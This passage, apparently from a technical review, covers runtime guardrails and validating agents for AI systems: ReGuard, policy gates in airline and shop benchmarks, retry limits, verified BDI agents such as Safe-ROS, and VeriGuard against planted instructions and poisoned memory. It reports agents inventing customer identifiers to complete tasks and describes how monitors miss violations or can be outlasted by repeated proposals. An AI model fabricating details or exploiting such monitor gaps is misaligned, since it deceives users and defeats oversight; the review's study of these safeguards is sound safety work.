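They then let other language models drive, with a guardrail that intervened only when needed. ReGuard produced the highest success rate for all three models. A more conventional monitor, which predicted only whether the next action would cause a collision, had the fewest failures. But it avoided failures by ending the simulation, which a real car can't do, and the cars reached their goal no more often than they did without the monitor. Adding a separately trained fallback hardly helped, because the monitor's alarms came too late. At 10 metres per second, an alarm one metre from an obstacle leaves a tenth of a second to steer.

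ReGuard's monitor still overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. It flagged only 56 percent of the proposed actions from which the fallback would have failed to recover. An 18.8 percent failure rate would also be far too high for a real car.

The second setting was an online shop. The agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget and could delete at most five items. In one run, an unguarded agent started with seven items worth $469.89 and deleted those costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The total fell each time, but the third deletion made failure unavoidable. The agent could delete only two more items, and the two cheapest left cost $34.00 and $16.99, which together are 99 cents over budget. ReGuard kept two cheap items and finished at $40.94. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with four or five for the unguarded Llama models. GPT-4o also managed seven without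 special training.

In the third setting, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. The experimenters told ReGuard which way to steer, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade rather than its judgement.

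The approach needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs. Such simulators exist for cars but are much rarer for office work. Each version of ReGuard also learns a fixed set of invariants, so it can't simply adopt a new rule.

### Why intercepting 94 percent of violations was not enough

Dantas and colleagues cite an experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) as evidence against relying on blocking. Two fairly small language models acted as customer service agents for a simulated airline and shop. In one version the agent acted directly, and in another the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the company's policy. Sah and colleagues counted a task as successful if the final database was correct, and as safely successful if the agent also broke no rules.

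| Agent and setting | Success without check | Success with check | Safe success without check | Safe success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The interception rate of 94.1 percent is for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Safe success was already close to zero without the check, so blocking did not cause the low figures, but it did not raise them much either.

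The main reason was that agents invented customer and order details. In one run without a check, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the task counted as a success. Sah and colleagues found invented or unsupported details in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop. The checker read text and had no reliable record of where each identifier came from.

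This is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1 percent. The paper defines that rate once as a share of proposals and elsewhere as a share of runs, and the rate probably excludes many of the invented details that the checker didn't recognise.

Dantas and colleagues instead attribute the result to agents inventing identifiers to get around blocked paths. The primary study gives this explanation little support, because the agents also invented identifiers when nothing was blocking them. Rejections alone also did little harm. Agents succeeded in 18.7 percent of runs with a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3 percent of runs with neither. The agents were poor at the task, and the check did not improve their performance. The versions with planning and checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

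Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. Ordinary code could enforce this, but it would also have to accept details the customer actually supplied.

### Gates that raised task success

Precise gates can help an agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied simulated airline tools that would carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbade. They added four gates, written in ordinary code, that read the database before each change. One gate checked the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already taken before allowing a cancellation.

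With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 50 tasks. A larger repeat gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 requests, only two of them correctly, but a designer who looked only at the overall improvement would have kept it.

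The most important difference from Sah and colleagues' experiment is probably that the cancellation gate looks up exact facts, while their checker was a language model interpreting a conversation. The tasks also matter, because when the correct outcome is to leave a booking alone, blocking its cancellation can be enough to complete the task, even if the agent doesn't know what to do next. Reddy and colleagues also judged success only by the final database, so the runs they counted as successful may include some in which the agent broke a rule along the way. This can't explain the whole difference in results, since Sah and colleagues' check barely changed success on that measure either. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and different versions of the benchmark.

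Gates add little when the tools already enforce the rules. In eight shop tasks with such tools, the success rate fell slightly with gates, from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected requests.

### Helping the proposer find another way

If a refusal gives no explanation, the agent may have to guess what to change. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared bare refusals, which stated only that a call had not run, with explanations that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Agents recovered from 34 blocked actions with bare refusals and 48 with explanations. Average task success was 68.9 percent with bare refusals, 70.9 percent with explanations and 72.7 percent without any guardrail.

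The guardrail can also work out a correction. If an account has spent $60 of a $100 budget and the agent proposes spending $70, software can reduce the amount to $40 and prove that the new call obeys the policy. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value and found a permitted correction for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. They have not yet connected the method to a working agent. A permitted correction may also be useless, for example if the agent was trying to buy a $70 ticket, so designers have to specify which changes preserve the user's intention.

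Some agents get stuck because they have skipped a required step. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns a company's manual into a map of permitted sequences of actions. If an agent tries to book a business trip before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and names the distance check as the next step. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task done before the trip is booked. A rule like this needs to let the agent stop when the task is impossible, for example when the flight is full.

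Some of the benefit may come just from making the agent think again. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests this by sending every proposed change back once, even if nothing was wrong with it. With GPT-4.1 in the airline tasks, sending everything back raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts from 26 to only 28 percent, while the real check raised it to 40 percent. With gpt-oss-120b, however, sending everything back worked as well as the real check.

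### Decisions that expire before they take effect

A validating agent's correct verdict can become wrong before the action happens. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given, but it should no longer authorise the payment.

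Their controller handles this in four steps:

1. When it allows an action, it records the facts, rules and authority behind the decision.
2. It logs every later change to the case.
3. If a change affects anything on which the decision relied, it withdraws permission and decides again. Permission does not return if the old value does.
4. Immediately before the action, it confirms that permission still stands, and no new event may enter the log between this check and the action.

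Bhadane and colleagues illustrated the method by replaying 42 invented cases, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. A system that never revisited its decisions let all 15 actions go ahead. The new controller held 14. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had been sent but before it took effect, so the controller had to arrange compensation. The controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler system, and held one harmless action.

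The authors wrote the cases and the rules themselves, and built the simpler system so that it could not re-check anything. The replay therefore shows that the logic works as intended, but does not show how often such problems occur in practice. The method relies on every relevant change reaching the log in time and every action passing through the controller.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several options for what the final check compares. They changed a real database just before an agent's write. Some changes made the write unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless.

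| What the final check does | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for any change in the system | 100% | 0% |
| Looks for a change in the relevant record | 80% | 0% |
| Tests the safety conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |
| Tests the same conditions separately, just before the write | 0% | 45.5% |

The last result shows why the check and the write have to be a single operation. The researchers timed each change to fall between the check and the write, so 45.5 percent is a worst case. When changes came at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2 percent.

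Testing the conditions protects only against problems that someone has listed, although it looks like the best option. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards outside the list, including deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the condition test missed all five. Checking for any change in the record caught three of them, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing which changes matter.

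The wording of the refusal again made a large difference. When the agents learned only that the record's version had changed, and saw an outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe write after 48.2 percent of refusals. They retried it after only 1.6 percent when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### Limits on retries

Designers usually limit how many times an agent may try again, but they disagree about what should happen once it reaches the limit. In a test of negotiating agents in *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), the seller may revise a rejected offer once, and if the revision is also rejected, the seller does nothing that round. When retries run out in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

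In *Think Before You Act*, an agent gets two chances to revise a change, and its next proposal then runs unchecked. Sah and colleagues' system also accepted the last proposal after three rejections. Limiting rejections keeps an experiment moving, but the limit should never apply to an invariant, because an agent could then get any action through by proposing it often enough.

A low limit has little downside. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, over 95 percent of rejections were not followed by another in the same turn. Only 28 runs reached the limit of three. In those runs, the checker returned the same reason each time, and only one run succeeded.

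Deadlock occurs when the agent needs something it has no permitted way to get. In one of Sankar and colleagues' tests, changes to a customer's data needed advance permission, but the setup provided no way to grant it, and the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Reviewers can check for deadlock before deployment by asking, for each possible refusal, which permitted action would satisfy the missing condition.

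Oscillation is harder to detect. An agent might propose A, then B, then A again, with the validating agent refusing both for different reasons. A refusal counter that resets whenever the proposal changes would never reach its limit, so the whole task should also have a refusal limit, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. The validating agent may also give inconsistent answers. Zhao and colleagues' checker blocked pouring water beside a live power strip, then allowed it although nothing had changed. Storing each refusal with the facts behind it prevents this, because the validating agent then refuses the same proposal until one of those facts changes.

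### When the check fails, and when to resume

When a check crashes, times out or lacks the data it needs, a fail-closed design refuses the action and a fail-open design allows it. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, so a bug in a gate can't block legitimate work, but it can let a forbidden cancellation through. Sankar and colleagues' guardrail fails closed, even when the missing data would make a rule appear satisfied. For example, if a list of blocked accounts failed to load, a rule that the recipient must not be on the list might seem to hold.

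Failing closed makes sense for a payment or a deletion, which can usually wait. A moving machine needs a fallback that is ready before the check fails, such as the stored sequence in black-box Simplex. Auto GCAS instead switches itself off when a subsystem it needs has failed, because a pilot is normally there to fly the aircraft.

If a timeout occurs after an action has begun, the action may have succeeded even though no reply arrived, so trying again could, for example, pay someone twice. Sankar and colleagues' guardrail records a single-use action before sending it and blocks any repeat while the outcome is unknown. Designers can also attach a unique number to each request so that the receiving system can detect duplicates.

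When an agent no longer detects a violation, it should wait for more evidence before returning to normal operation, because switching back at once can cause chattering, or rapid switching between normal operation and the fallback. For example, a robot that brakes whenever a person comes within 1.5 metres could wait until the person has been at least 2 metres away for two seconds before it moves again.

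Before a software agent resumes, it should read the current state again, because a person who stepped in may have changed it or an attempt to undo an action may have only partly worked. It should then make a new proposal instead of carrying out the pending one. If the validating agent failed, someone also has to confirm that the system is still in a recoverable state before restarting the check, because the proof that the system will stay safe assumes it starts in such a state.

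## Verifying the validating agent and the code that enforces its verdict

A validating agent can contain mistakes, and so can the code that halts a motor or cancels a payment when the agent rejects an action. Tests cover only some of the situations the agent will meet. If the agent is small and has explicit beliefs and plans, engineers can often check its behaviour in every situation its inputs can describe.

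### Running every combination of inputs

Model checking explores every possible run of a system and checks a formula against each one. Engineers usually write a simplified model of the system first, and the real program may then differ from the model. Program model checking avoids this by running the program itself. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply it to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, using a model checker called AJPF. The method works roughly as follows:

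1. The engineer lists every percept that can affect the agent. A percept is a piece of incoming information, such as "there is an obstacle", that becomes a belief.
2. A small program stands in for the outside world. Whenever it supplies new percepts, it picks a random subset of the list.
3. At each random choice, the model checker saves the state of the whole program, follows one option, and later comes back to try the others.
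4. When a path reaches a state that the checker has already explored, the checker abandons that path. Once no options remain, it has covered every possible run.
5. If a run breaks the formula, the engineer can replay that run to find the mistake.

The cruise control program in Dennis's experiment has four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. These form 16 possible subsets, and any subset can follow any other. The formula required that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always sooner or later believe that again or believe it is braking. Checking this took 4,906 states and just over 32 minutes. With Dennis's assumptions about how drivers behave, it took 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

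The faster proof doesn't cover a driver who presses both pedals. Ferrando and Dennis therefore use one description of the environment to generate both the model used in the proof and the monitor used on the road, so the monitor checks the same assumptions the proof makes.

According to *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), the toolkit that includes AJPF supplies new percepts by default only after the agent has acted. This saves time and is fairly safe if the agent decides much faster than the world changes. But it could be a serious omission for an agent that does nothing until an obstacle appears. If such an agent starts with a clear view, it will never act, so it will receive no new percepts during that run.

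### What the agent believes and what happens

These proofs concern the agent's choices given its beliefs. An ordinary safety proof would try to show □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead show □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They consider it most important to establish that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. Such an agent can still act on a false belief, as with the overlooked glass door.

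The limitation comes from the random stand-in world, where actions have no effect on percepts. In an example from Dennis's manual, the model checker rejects the statement "if the car accelerates, it will eventually believe it is at the speed limit", because the random percepts might never include the speed limit. Engineers instead prove that if accelerating always eventually leads to that belief, the car will finish its manoeuvre. Whoever verifies the engine and the speed sensor has to establish the condition.

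Dennis and colleagues show how to get from beliefs to the world with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. The model checker established that if the robot never believes it has seen anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
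- The robot is always in the square where it believes it is.
- The person stays still.

A theorem prover proved from these assumptions that the robot will eventually find the person. The proof fails if the person can move, because the two might never be in the same square. Engineers can test each assumption separately, which would be much harder if the assumptions were hidden in a simulator's code.

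AJPF can't express deadlines, so engineers need another tool for those. Dennis describes a study of vehicle platoons, in which vehicles follow one another automatically. The researchers used AJPF to show that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the leader has confirmed its request. They then used UppAal, a model checker with clocks, on a simplified version of the agent to show that the vehicle ahead has made room by the time a confirmation arrives. They also proved that results from the two simplified systems can be combined for the full one. So a vehicle never starts to join before there is room, as long as it believes the leader has confirmed only when it has received a confirmation.

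Combined proofs can have gaps where their parts meet. In another of Dennis's examples, the proof for a rescue rover relies on one agent always choosing the location with the strongest heat signal, but the model checker established this only for particular locations written into the stand-in world.

### An inspection robot that stops near obstacles

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) took one safety requirement from a hazard analysis to a physical robot. The robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle intended for routine inspections at a UK nuclear site. Its navigation software uses ROS, a common framework for passing messages between a robot's programs. The software plans routes using lidar, a laser scanner, but noise or an error in the robot's estimated position can cause an unsafe move.

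The requirement was that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. Benjumea and colleagues made it specific: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. That distance is enough only at very low speeds, as the stopping-distance calculations showed. In FRET's structured English, the rule became "whenever too_close agilex_agent shall eventually satisfy stopped", where "agilex_agent" is the validating agent. FRET translated this into

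□(too close → ◇stopped).

The validating agent is a BDI program with a single plan. When it acquires the belief "too close", it sends a stop signal and then adds the belief "stopped". A refusal travels from the lidar to the wheels in three steps:

1. A Java program reads each lidar scan and finds the smallest distance. If this is below 0.05 metres, it gives the agent the percept "too close".
2. The agent carries out its plan, and the Java program publishes the message "true" on a channel reserved for stop signals.
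3. A Python program called the interceptor receives the message. It normally passes velocity commands from the navigation software to the wheels unchanged, but after a "true" message it replaces them with zero velocity.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent and the interceptor separately. They used AJPF to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it will eventually believe it has stopped. They then rewrote the interceptor's main logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny automatically proved three obligations, one for each part of the program.

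| Part of the interceptor | What Dafny proved |
|---|---|
| Start-up | No stop request is active |
| Receiving a stop message | The stop flag takes the value in the message, true or false |
| Receiving a velocity command | The output is zero if the flag is true, and otherwise equals the command |

The researchers then tested the whole system. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped the robot so often that they adjusted the route planner to keep the robot away from obstacles, but the agent still had to step in several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

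### Reviewing the Safe-ROS proofs

The model checker, AJPF, has no clock, so the formula it checks replaces "stop immediately" with "eventually believe that it has stopped". A robot that hit a barrel and stopped an hour later would satisfy this formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a real-time check like the one for vehicle platoons.

The proof may also be vacuous, meaning that the property is true only because the situation it concerns never arises. The statement "whenever this lift catches fire, its doors open" is true of a lift that never catches fire, even if its doors cannot open. Likewise, □(too close → ◇stopped) is true of any agent that never believes it is too close.

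In the code excerpt that Benjumea and colleagues print, the stand-in world generates only one percept at random, "stopped", and never generates "too close". If the full program does the same, the model checker never examined the agent's response to an obstacle, and the proof would have succeeded even for an agent with no plans. Dennis and colleagues point out this danger in their search example, where without a source of percepts they could only have checked how the robot behaves when it sees nobody.

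A reviewer should therefore look in the project's public code for a place where the stand-in world generates "too close". It is also possible to ask the model checker directly, by having it try to prove

□¬B(too close).

This attempt should fail and produce a run in which the agent believes it is too close. If it succeeds, the original proof is vacuous. The reviewer should also check that an obstacle can appear after a clear start, since the toolkit's default timing could rule that out.

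Adding the missing percept wouldn't be enough, because the plan itself adds the belief "stopped". Someone could delete the stop command from the plan and the formula would still hold. Reviewers can look for this weakness by breaking the agent on purpose and checking whether the proof then fails. AJPF could check a better formula here,

□(B(too close) → ◇A(stop)),

where A(stop) means that the agent's latest action was to send the stop signal. This formula fails if someone deletes the command. To say something about the robot's motion as well, the belief "stopped" should come from wheel sensors instead of the plan. The engineers could then prove a conditional statement like the one about the accelerating car, and test separately whether a stop signal really stops the wheels.

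Another problem is that the Dafny proof covers a hand-written copy of the interceptor, not the Python program that runs on the robot. According to the paper, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. In the Dafny version, however, the flag stays true until a "false" message arrives, and the printed Java excerpt sends only "true".

There are two likely explanations. The robot may stay stopped until something outside the excerpt clears the flag, which is safe but inconvenient. Or the Python program may have a timeout that the Dafny version leaves out, in which case the proof doesn't cover resumption. A timeout could be dangerous if the agent sends a signal only when it first acquires the belief "too close", because the interceptor would let the robot drive on once the timeout expired, even with the obstacle still there.

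Comparing the code with the machine it controls brings up several more questions:

- **What happens if the agent crashes?** The flag starts as false, so an interceptor that never hears from the agent forwards every command. This is a fail-open design. The agent could instead send an "all clear" several times a second, with the interceptor stopping the robot whenever one is overdue.
- **How soon does the robot receive the zero command?** In the Dafny version, a stop message sets the flag but sends nothing to the wheels. The zero goes out when the next velocity command arrives. If commands come ten times a second and the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second, it could cover the whole 5 centimetres first.
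- **Does zero mean zero in every direction?** The Dafny version represents a velocity as three whole numbers. A ROS velocity command has six decimal numbers, three for movement and three for rotation, and the Python program has to set them all to zero.
- **Where does the 5 centimetres start?** Lidar measures distance from the sensor. If the sensor sits 20 centimetres behind the robot's front edge, an obstacle ahead will hit the robot before the reading drops to 5 centimetres, unless the software corrects for the difference.

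The agent and the navigation software also share a computer and a lidar, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues did this to save resources and intend the final system to have separate hardware. The two are still partly independent, since the agent runs in Java and the navigation software in Python and C++.

The laboratory tests are probably better evidence that the agent reacts to obstacles than the model check is, because "too close" certainly arose in the tests. But Benjumea and colleagues don't report the number of trials, the robot's speed or its stopping distances, so the tests don't give a failure rate.

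They acknowledge most of the wider limits. The proofs leave out sensor errors, message delays and faulty motors, and nobody has verified ROS or the operating system. Stopping may also be unsafe if the robot is next to a hazard. They call the system a proof of concept and accept that a simple hardware cut-off could do its current job. An agent would be more useful for responses that a cut-off can't perform, such as driving back to the door.

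### Checks that continue while the agent runs

A proof made before deployment starts from a fixed initial state, but once the agent is running, its operator may want to know how likely the agent is to succeed from its current state. *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) proposes building a Markov model of all the agent's possible behaviour in advance. A monitor then tracks the running agent's state in the model, and a model checker recalculates the probabilities from that state.

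Suppose an inspection robot has enough battery for three attempts to open a valve, and each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success. Before it starts, its chance of opening the valve is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. After two failures, the chance falls to 60 percent. An operator who sees the new figure might call the robot back while it still has enough power to return.

Building the model is usually the most demanding step, and this method does it only once. Unlike the model that *AgentGuard* learns, one built in advance can include a failure that has never happened, although someone still has to supply the failure's probability. Farrell and colleagues report no measurements of the method's speed or accuracy. The method only reports probabilities, so another component has to act on them.

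Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, put enforcement inside the agent. They use AgentSpeak, another BDI language, and let the programmer attach a temporal-logic formula to a plan. A monitor checks the formula as beliefs and goals change, including changes caused by other agents. If the formula fails, the agent suspends the plan instead of abandoning it. The software then works out what must happen before the plan can resume, which is usually that whatever caused the violation is reversed.

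In a demonstration, an assistant is booking a dentist's appointment for three o'clock, on condition that the time stays free. The user then says that the time is taken, and the assistant suspends the booking. When the user frees the time again, the assistant resumes the booking and completes it.

This is convenient, but the logic is doubtful. "The time never becomes blocked" is a safety property, so a violation is permanent. Under Ferrando and Cardoso's rules, the resumed plan keeps its full history, including when the time became blocked. On a strict reading, the formula is still false and the agent should immediately suspend the plan again. They probably need the condition "do not continue while the time is blocked", which a programmer could write directly. They omit the formal proofs that would settle the question.

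The demonstration also shows the limits of checking beliefs and goals but not actions. The assistant's plan starts by sending the request to the dentist, and the user reports the conflict a second after asking for the booking. The request has probably gone out by then, and suspending the plan doesn't recall it. The system would still need a check that could block each message before it is sent. The method also assumes that the agent can observe every relevant event.

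### When the validator is a language model

A language model is much harder to verify than a BDI agent. Four true-or-false percepts have 16 combinations, whereas a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Even with unlimited computing power, there would often be no formal definition of a correct answer to check against, because nobody has a formula for whether the user would have agreed to an action.

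Engineers can still verify the code around the model by treating the model's verdict as an unpredictable input. For example, a payment gate might submit each payment to a language model for approval and also check the recipient against a permitted list. The model may approve, refuse or return something unusable, and the recipient may or may not be on the list, which makes six cases. A model checker can show that no payment goes to an unlisted recipient, whatever the language model returns, and that an unusable answer never releases money. The model checker can't show that the language model will refuse a fraudulent payment to a listed recipient.

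Another approach is to have the language model write the guard in advance, as an ordinary program that people can verify. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do this in five steps:

1. A user states a rule in plain language, for example that an agent may not email anyone outside the company. A language model writes a Python function to enforce the rule, along with formal constraints that the function must satisfy.
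2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
3. It generates tests and rewrites the function until they pass.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that if certain conditions hold before the function runs, the required conditions will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another attempt.
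5. At run time, a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the values the function needs, such as the recipients of an email. The function then allows or refuses the action.

The proof in the fourth step shows only that the function satisfies its constraints. Suppose a constraint says that every permitted address must end in "company.com". An address at "evilcompany.com" also ends that way, so the function would permit it and the proof would still succeed. Language models write both the function and the constraint, so they may well make the same mistake in both. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on a person checking the constraints. The loop can also reach its limit without producing a proof, so a builder should make sure that an unproved function never goes into service.

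Even when the proof is correct, an error in the final step can also let a forbidden action through. The published instructions for *VeriGuard* include an example in which the agent is about to email two people, one identified by address and the other, Dona Jhonson, only by name. The sample answer gives an address for both, although the text contains none for Jhonson. If the model guesses a company address and the agent's mail program uses a private one, the function will approve an email it should have refused. When the action is a structured tool call, ordinary code can read the real address from the call.

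The main test used simulated agents under attack from planted instructions and poisoned memory, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model. Without a defence, 51.9 percent of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 42.1 percent of their tasks. The table shows how *VeriGuard* performed with different responses to a violation.

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
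| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

A simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack. Agents using it completed 40.2 percent of their tasks, about as many as with *VeriGuard* when it only blocked actions or tool calls. The improvement to 63.3 percent may therefore come mostly from explaining the refusal, which doesn't require a proof.

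In two further tests, the system decided which requests for hospital records and which website actions to allow. It made no mistakes with the hospital records. On the websites, it caught every forbidden action with one language model and 99 percent with the other two, and 5 to 9 percent of its refusals were false alarms. A complete and correct proof would have ruled out the misses, so the guarantee doesn't cover the whole guardrail.

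Miculicich and colleagues also tested *VeriGuard* by adding its parts one at a time. Successful attacks fell to zero before the formal proof was added, so this benchmark couldn't show whether the proof made the agents safer. A more informative test would use policies with several interacting rules and count how many generated functions pass their tests but fail the proof.

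## Testing the whole and stating what it assures

A safety system can fail even when each of its parts does its job. The sensors of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been detecting her for more than five seconds before the crash. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that in that time the car's software classified her as a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, then alternately as each, then as a bicycle, unknown, and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors detected an object in the road.

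Tool-using agents are even harder to test, since the same request can lead to different actions each time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should judge whole runs under realistic conditions and decide how much variation is acceptable instead of expecting identical results. For a validating agent, a whole run starts with the evidence the agent receives and ends with the effect of its verdict on the machine or the task.

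### Five measurements

Suppose a team tests a delivery robot's validating agent with 1,000 unsafe proposals and 10,000 safe ones, then lets the robot attempt 1,000 ordinary deliveries.

| Measure | Result | What this figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 40 of 1,000 unsafe proposals passed | Alarms that come too late |
| False alarms | 100 of 10,000 safe proposals stopped | Any harm the needless stops cause |
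| Time to verdict | 20 of the 960 correct alarms came too late | Whether the fallback works |
| Successful recoveries | The robot stayed safe after 920 of the 940 timely alarms | Whether the robot gets anything done |
| Tasks finished safely | 870 of 1,000 deliveries | Why the other 130 failed |

The agent prevents harm in 92 percent of cases. It catches 96 percent of unsafe proposals, which is the figure a seller would probably quote, but some alarms are late and the fallback sometimes fails.

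*Silent Failures in Physical AI* proposes reporting both the share of unsafe actions that trigger an intervention and the share that trigger one before the action becomes irrevocable. Here those figures are 96 and 94 percent, so the intervention came too late for 2 percent of unsafe actions. The same review proposes a score for how far actions still exceed their limits after an intervention. That score is an average over all actions and constraints, so one severe violation may barely change it when thousands of other actions are harmless, and a tester should also report the worst case.

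The average delay can also be low when many verdicts are late. An agent that makes ten checks a second makes 864,000 a day. If one check in 1,000 takes half a second, 864 verdicts a day may be late, even if the average delay is only 20 milliseconds. The longest delay and the share of verdicts that meet the deadline are more useful measures.

Testers have to run the system with and without the validating agent to learn what it contributes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three quantities for this comparison. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component, so a report that gives only the gain doesn't show how much hazard remains.

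The gain can also be negative. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) compares the landing sites that a drone chooses with and without a monitor, on a scale from −1 to 1. A monitor that rejects too many safe sites can be dangerous, because a drone in an emergency has little time to find another. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests of camera-guided aircraft landing, several monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Each added monitor caught more errors but made the system less available.

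### A day's alarms

When unsafe actions are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a company's software agents propose 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unsafe. The validating agent catches 96 percent of the unsafe actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of the safe ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Safe actions | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

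About one alarm in a hundred is real. The 0.4 misses a day add up to about 146 a year.

If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the company needs about 34 hours of reviewing a day, or more than four full-time staff. These reviewers would see about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and would probably start approving actions without much thought, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment seem to have done.

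Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers much more than improving detection. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would leave about ten false alarms a day, so roughly half of all alarms would be real. Raising the detection rate from 96 to 99 percent would catch only 0.3 more unsafe actions a day.

One way to reduce the false alarms that reach reviewers is to run a slower, more careful check on the stopped actions only. Suppose this second check clears 95 percent of the false alarms and upholds 98 percent of the real ones. Reviewers would then get about 59 alarms a day, about one in six of them real. However, misses would rise from 0.4 to about 0.6 a day, because the second check would release a few unsafe actions that the first had stopped.

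False alarms matter even more when the fallback can do harm, so the designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS had good reason to rank "do no harm" first. If one needless intervention in 100 caused an accident, the thousand false alarms would cause ten accidents a day, slightly more than the 9.6 unsafe actions the agent stops.

### How many trials a claim needs

A test without a single miss doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent unsafe trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

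*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Supporting a claim of "under 1 in 1,000" therefore requires about 3,000 unsafe trials with no misses, or more trials if any misses occur.

| Misses in the test | Unsafe trials needed to support "under 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

These numbers apply only if the validating agent stays the same throughout testing. A team that repairs it after a miss has a new agent, and should start counting again with new cases. The team should also choose the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong.

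Small tests support much weaker claims than their percentages suggest. An agent that misses 2 of 50 unsafe actions in a test has a measured miss rate of 4 percent, but its true miss rate could be as high as 12 percent.

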